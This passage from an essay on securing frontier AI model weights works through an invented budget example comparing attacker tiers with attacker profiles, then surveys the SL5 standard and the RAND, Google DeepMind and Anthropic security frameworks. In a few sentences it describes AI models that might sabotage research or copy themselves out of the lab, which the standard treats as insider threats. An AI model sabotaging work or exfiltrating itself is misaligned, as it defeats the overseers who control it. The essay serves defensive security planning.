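The choice between a tier and a profile matters most to a lab that can't afford everything. In an invented example, a lab has $10 million and can buy packages of software, personnel and physical controls for $5 million each. Each package cuts the chance of theft by its own route by 80 percent. The lab is worried about an OC4 state team and a researcher who has access to the weights. (A gang that was weaker than the state team on every route would not change the results.)

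| Route to the weights | State team | Researcher | OC4 by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| An employee's access | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Physical access | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The last column describes the attacker the lab plans for if it applies RAND's definition literally. That attacker is as good as the researcher at using an employee's access and as good as the state team at everything else.

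If the attacker tries all three routes and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). With software and personnel controls, for example, the state team's chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.7, or about 40 percent.

| What the lab buys | State team | Researcher | Either, equally likely | OC4 by definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 66% | 69% | 86% |
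| Software and personnel | 40% | 22% | 31% | 45% |
| Software and physical | 32% | 61% | 47% | 66% |
| Personnel and physical | 55% | 18% | 36% | 59% |

A tier can lead a lab to the right decision even if it describes an attacker who doesn't exist. A lab that plans by tier buys software and personnel controls because they leave its imagined attacker with the lowest chance of success, 45 percent. If the lab instead plans by profile and thinks the state team and the researcher are equally likely to attack, it buys the same controls, because they also give the lowest average chance of success, 31 percent.

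The tier and the profile lead to different purchases if the government has warned the lab about a foreign intelligence service and the lab trusts its own staff. The lab's profile then contains only the state team, and the best purchase is software and physical controls. These reduce the state team's chance of success to 32 percent, while the purchase based on the tier would have left it at 40 percent. By following the definition of OC4, the lab would have spent $5 million defending against an insider's ability that this state team didn't have.

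Following the profile is risky, though, because the lab may be wrong about who will attack. If the thief turns out to be a researcher, software and physical controls leave a 61 percent chance of theft, compared with 22 percent under the tier's choice. Following the profile therefore lowers the chance of theft by 7 percentage points if the profile is right, but raises it by about 40 if it is wrong. Software and physical controls are the best choice only if the lab puts the chance that the attacker is a researcher below about 15 percent. Above about 81 percent, personnel and physical controls are best, and between those two thresholds, the tier's choice is best.

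A tier that combines several attackers protects a lab that guesses wrong about which one will come, and most labs have little basis for being 85 percent sure. This is a stronger defense of tiers than their simplicity. The range depends on the invented numbers and would shrink if researchers were less likely to succeed or if personnel controls did less to stop them.

The objection about order matters more when the budget is smaller. With only $5 million, a lab that plans by tier buys personnel controls first because they are the most effective against the attacker with every OC3 capacity. Against the state team, they lower the chance of theft only from 72 percent to 66 percent, whereas software controls would have lowered it to 50 percent. With $15 million, the lab buys all three packages and doesn't have to choose between them. A profile is therefore most valuable when a lab is deciding what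 to build first, and it loses its value as the lab completes the level.

### What the SL5 standard and company frameworks do

Current practice mixes the two approaches. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins with a tier, using RAND's OC5 operation as its main adversary. The standard is a first draft from a task force whose acknowledgments include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the group wants American labs to be able to activate SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. It also warns that labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

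Thiergart and colleagues adopt the tier but don't proceed strictly from one level to the next. They put measures with long lead times first, including secure buildings, hardware purchases and new security features in AI chips, which take manufacturers years to develop. RAND treated slow measures as an exception, but Thiergart and colleagues plan the whole order of work around them. This partly answers the objection about misordering, since a lab can tell that a building takes longer than a software update without knowing its attacker. It doesn't help a lab choose between two measures that take equally long.

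Other parts of the standard depend on what the attacker wants. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rules that apply depend on whether the lab is guarding mainly against theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage, AI systems that escape control, and theft of research ideas. Two labs at SL5 could therefore need different buildings, even though they face the same tier of attacker.

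Staff are also ranked, on five sensitivity levels that set how deeply a lab vets and monitors each person. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this is enough, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a state attacker or needs the government's help. A lab may therefore find it no easier to secure reliable insiders with money than a state does to recruit disloyal ones.

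The standard also covers AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, which it classes as insider threats. Such a model would have no budget or staff, so it does not fit naturally on a scale of resources. Thiergart and colleagues say that the defenses against it overlap substantially with those against states, which again makes combining the measures less wasteful than it looks.

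RAND has itself moved away from a single scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and for research ideas, and give the example of a lab that pursues level 4 for its weights while staying at level 2 for its ideas. The two scales are not fully independent, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call their framework descriptive. It describes what a lab would need to do to protect a given idea from a given tier of attacker, and the lab decides whether that is worthwhile.

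Company frameworks name both tiers and kinds of attacker. A newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes Security Level 2+, a new standard for models at risk of misuse. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. RAND puts both in OC3, so Google DeepMind aims to defend against much the same attackers as SL3 without committing itself to every SL3 measure, and the plus sign doesn't show which ones it has left out. The omissions could be the sort of adaptation RAND invited, or they could mean that the company isn't ready for the rest of SL3.

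Anthropic's policy also uses both. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company must now protect against insider threats, and its recommendations for the industry include SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the CEO. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps those recommendations in a separate chapter.

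| Document | RAND level | Kinds of attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | SL2, with additions | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | SL4 | Insiders, up to and including the CEO |
| SL5 standard, first draft | SL5 | OC5 operations, insiders and misaligned AI models |

A single scale can also help companies make shared commitments, as the split between what Anthropic does and what it recommends shows. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments, such as reaching a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. Companies that want to hold each other to a promise need one that is short and easy to compare. "Everyone reaches SL4" is better for this than a profile that each company has fitted to its own attackers.

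Naming the attackers is more useful when a company wants to admit the limits of its security, as Anthropic did when its August risk report excluded sophisticated insiders. The company added that no other frontier developer had good enough security either. But "sophisticated insiders" is vague, and it's unclear whether the term includes an engineer at a cloud provider who can reach the machines. A company would be much clearer if it gave separate levels for its own researchers, its contractors and its cloud provider's staff.
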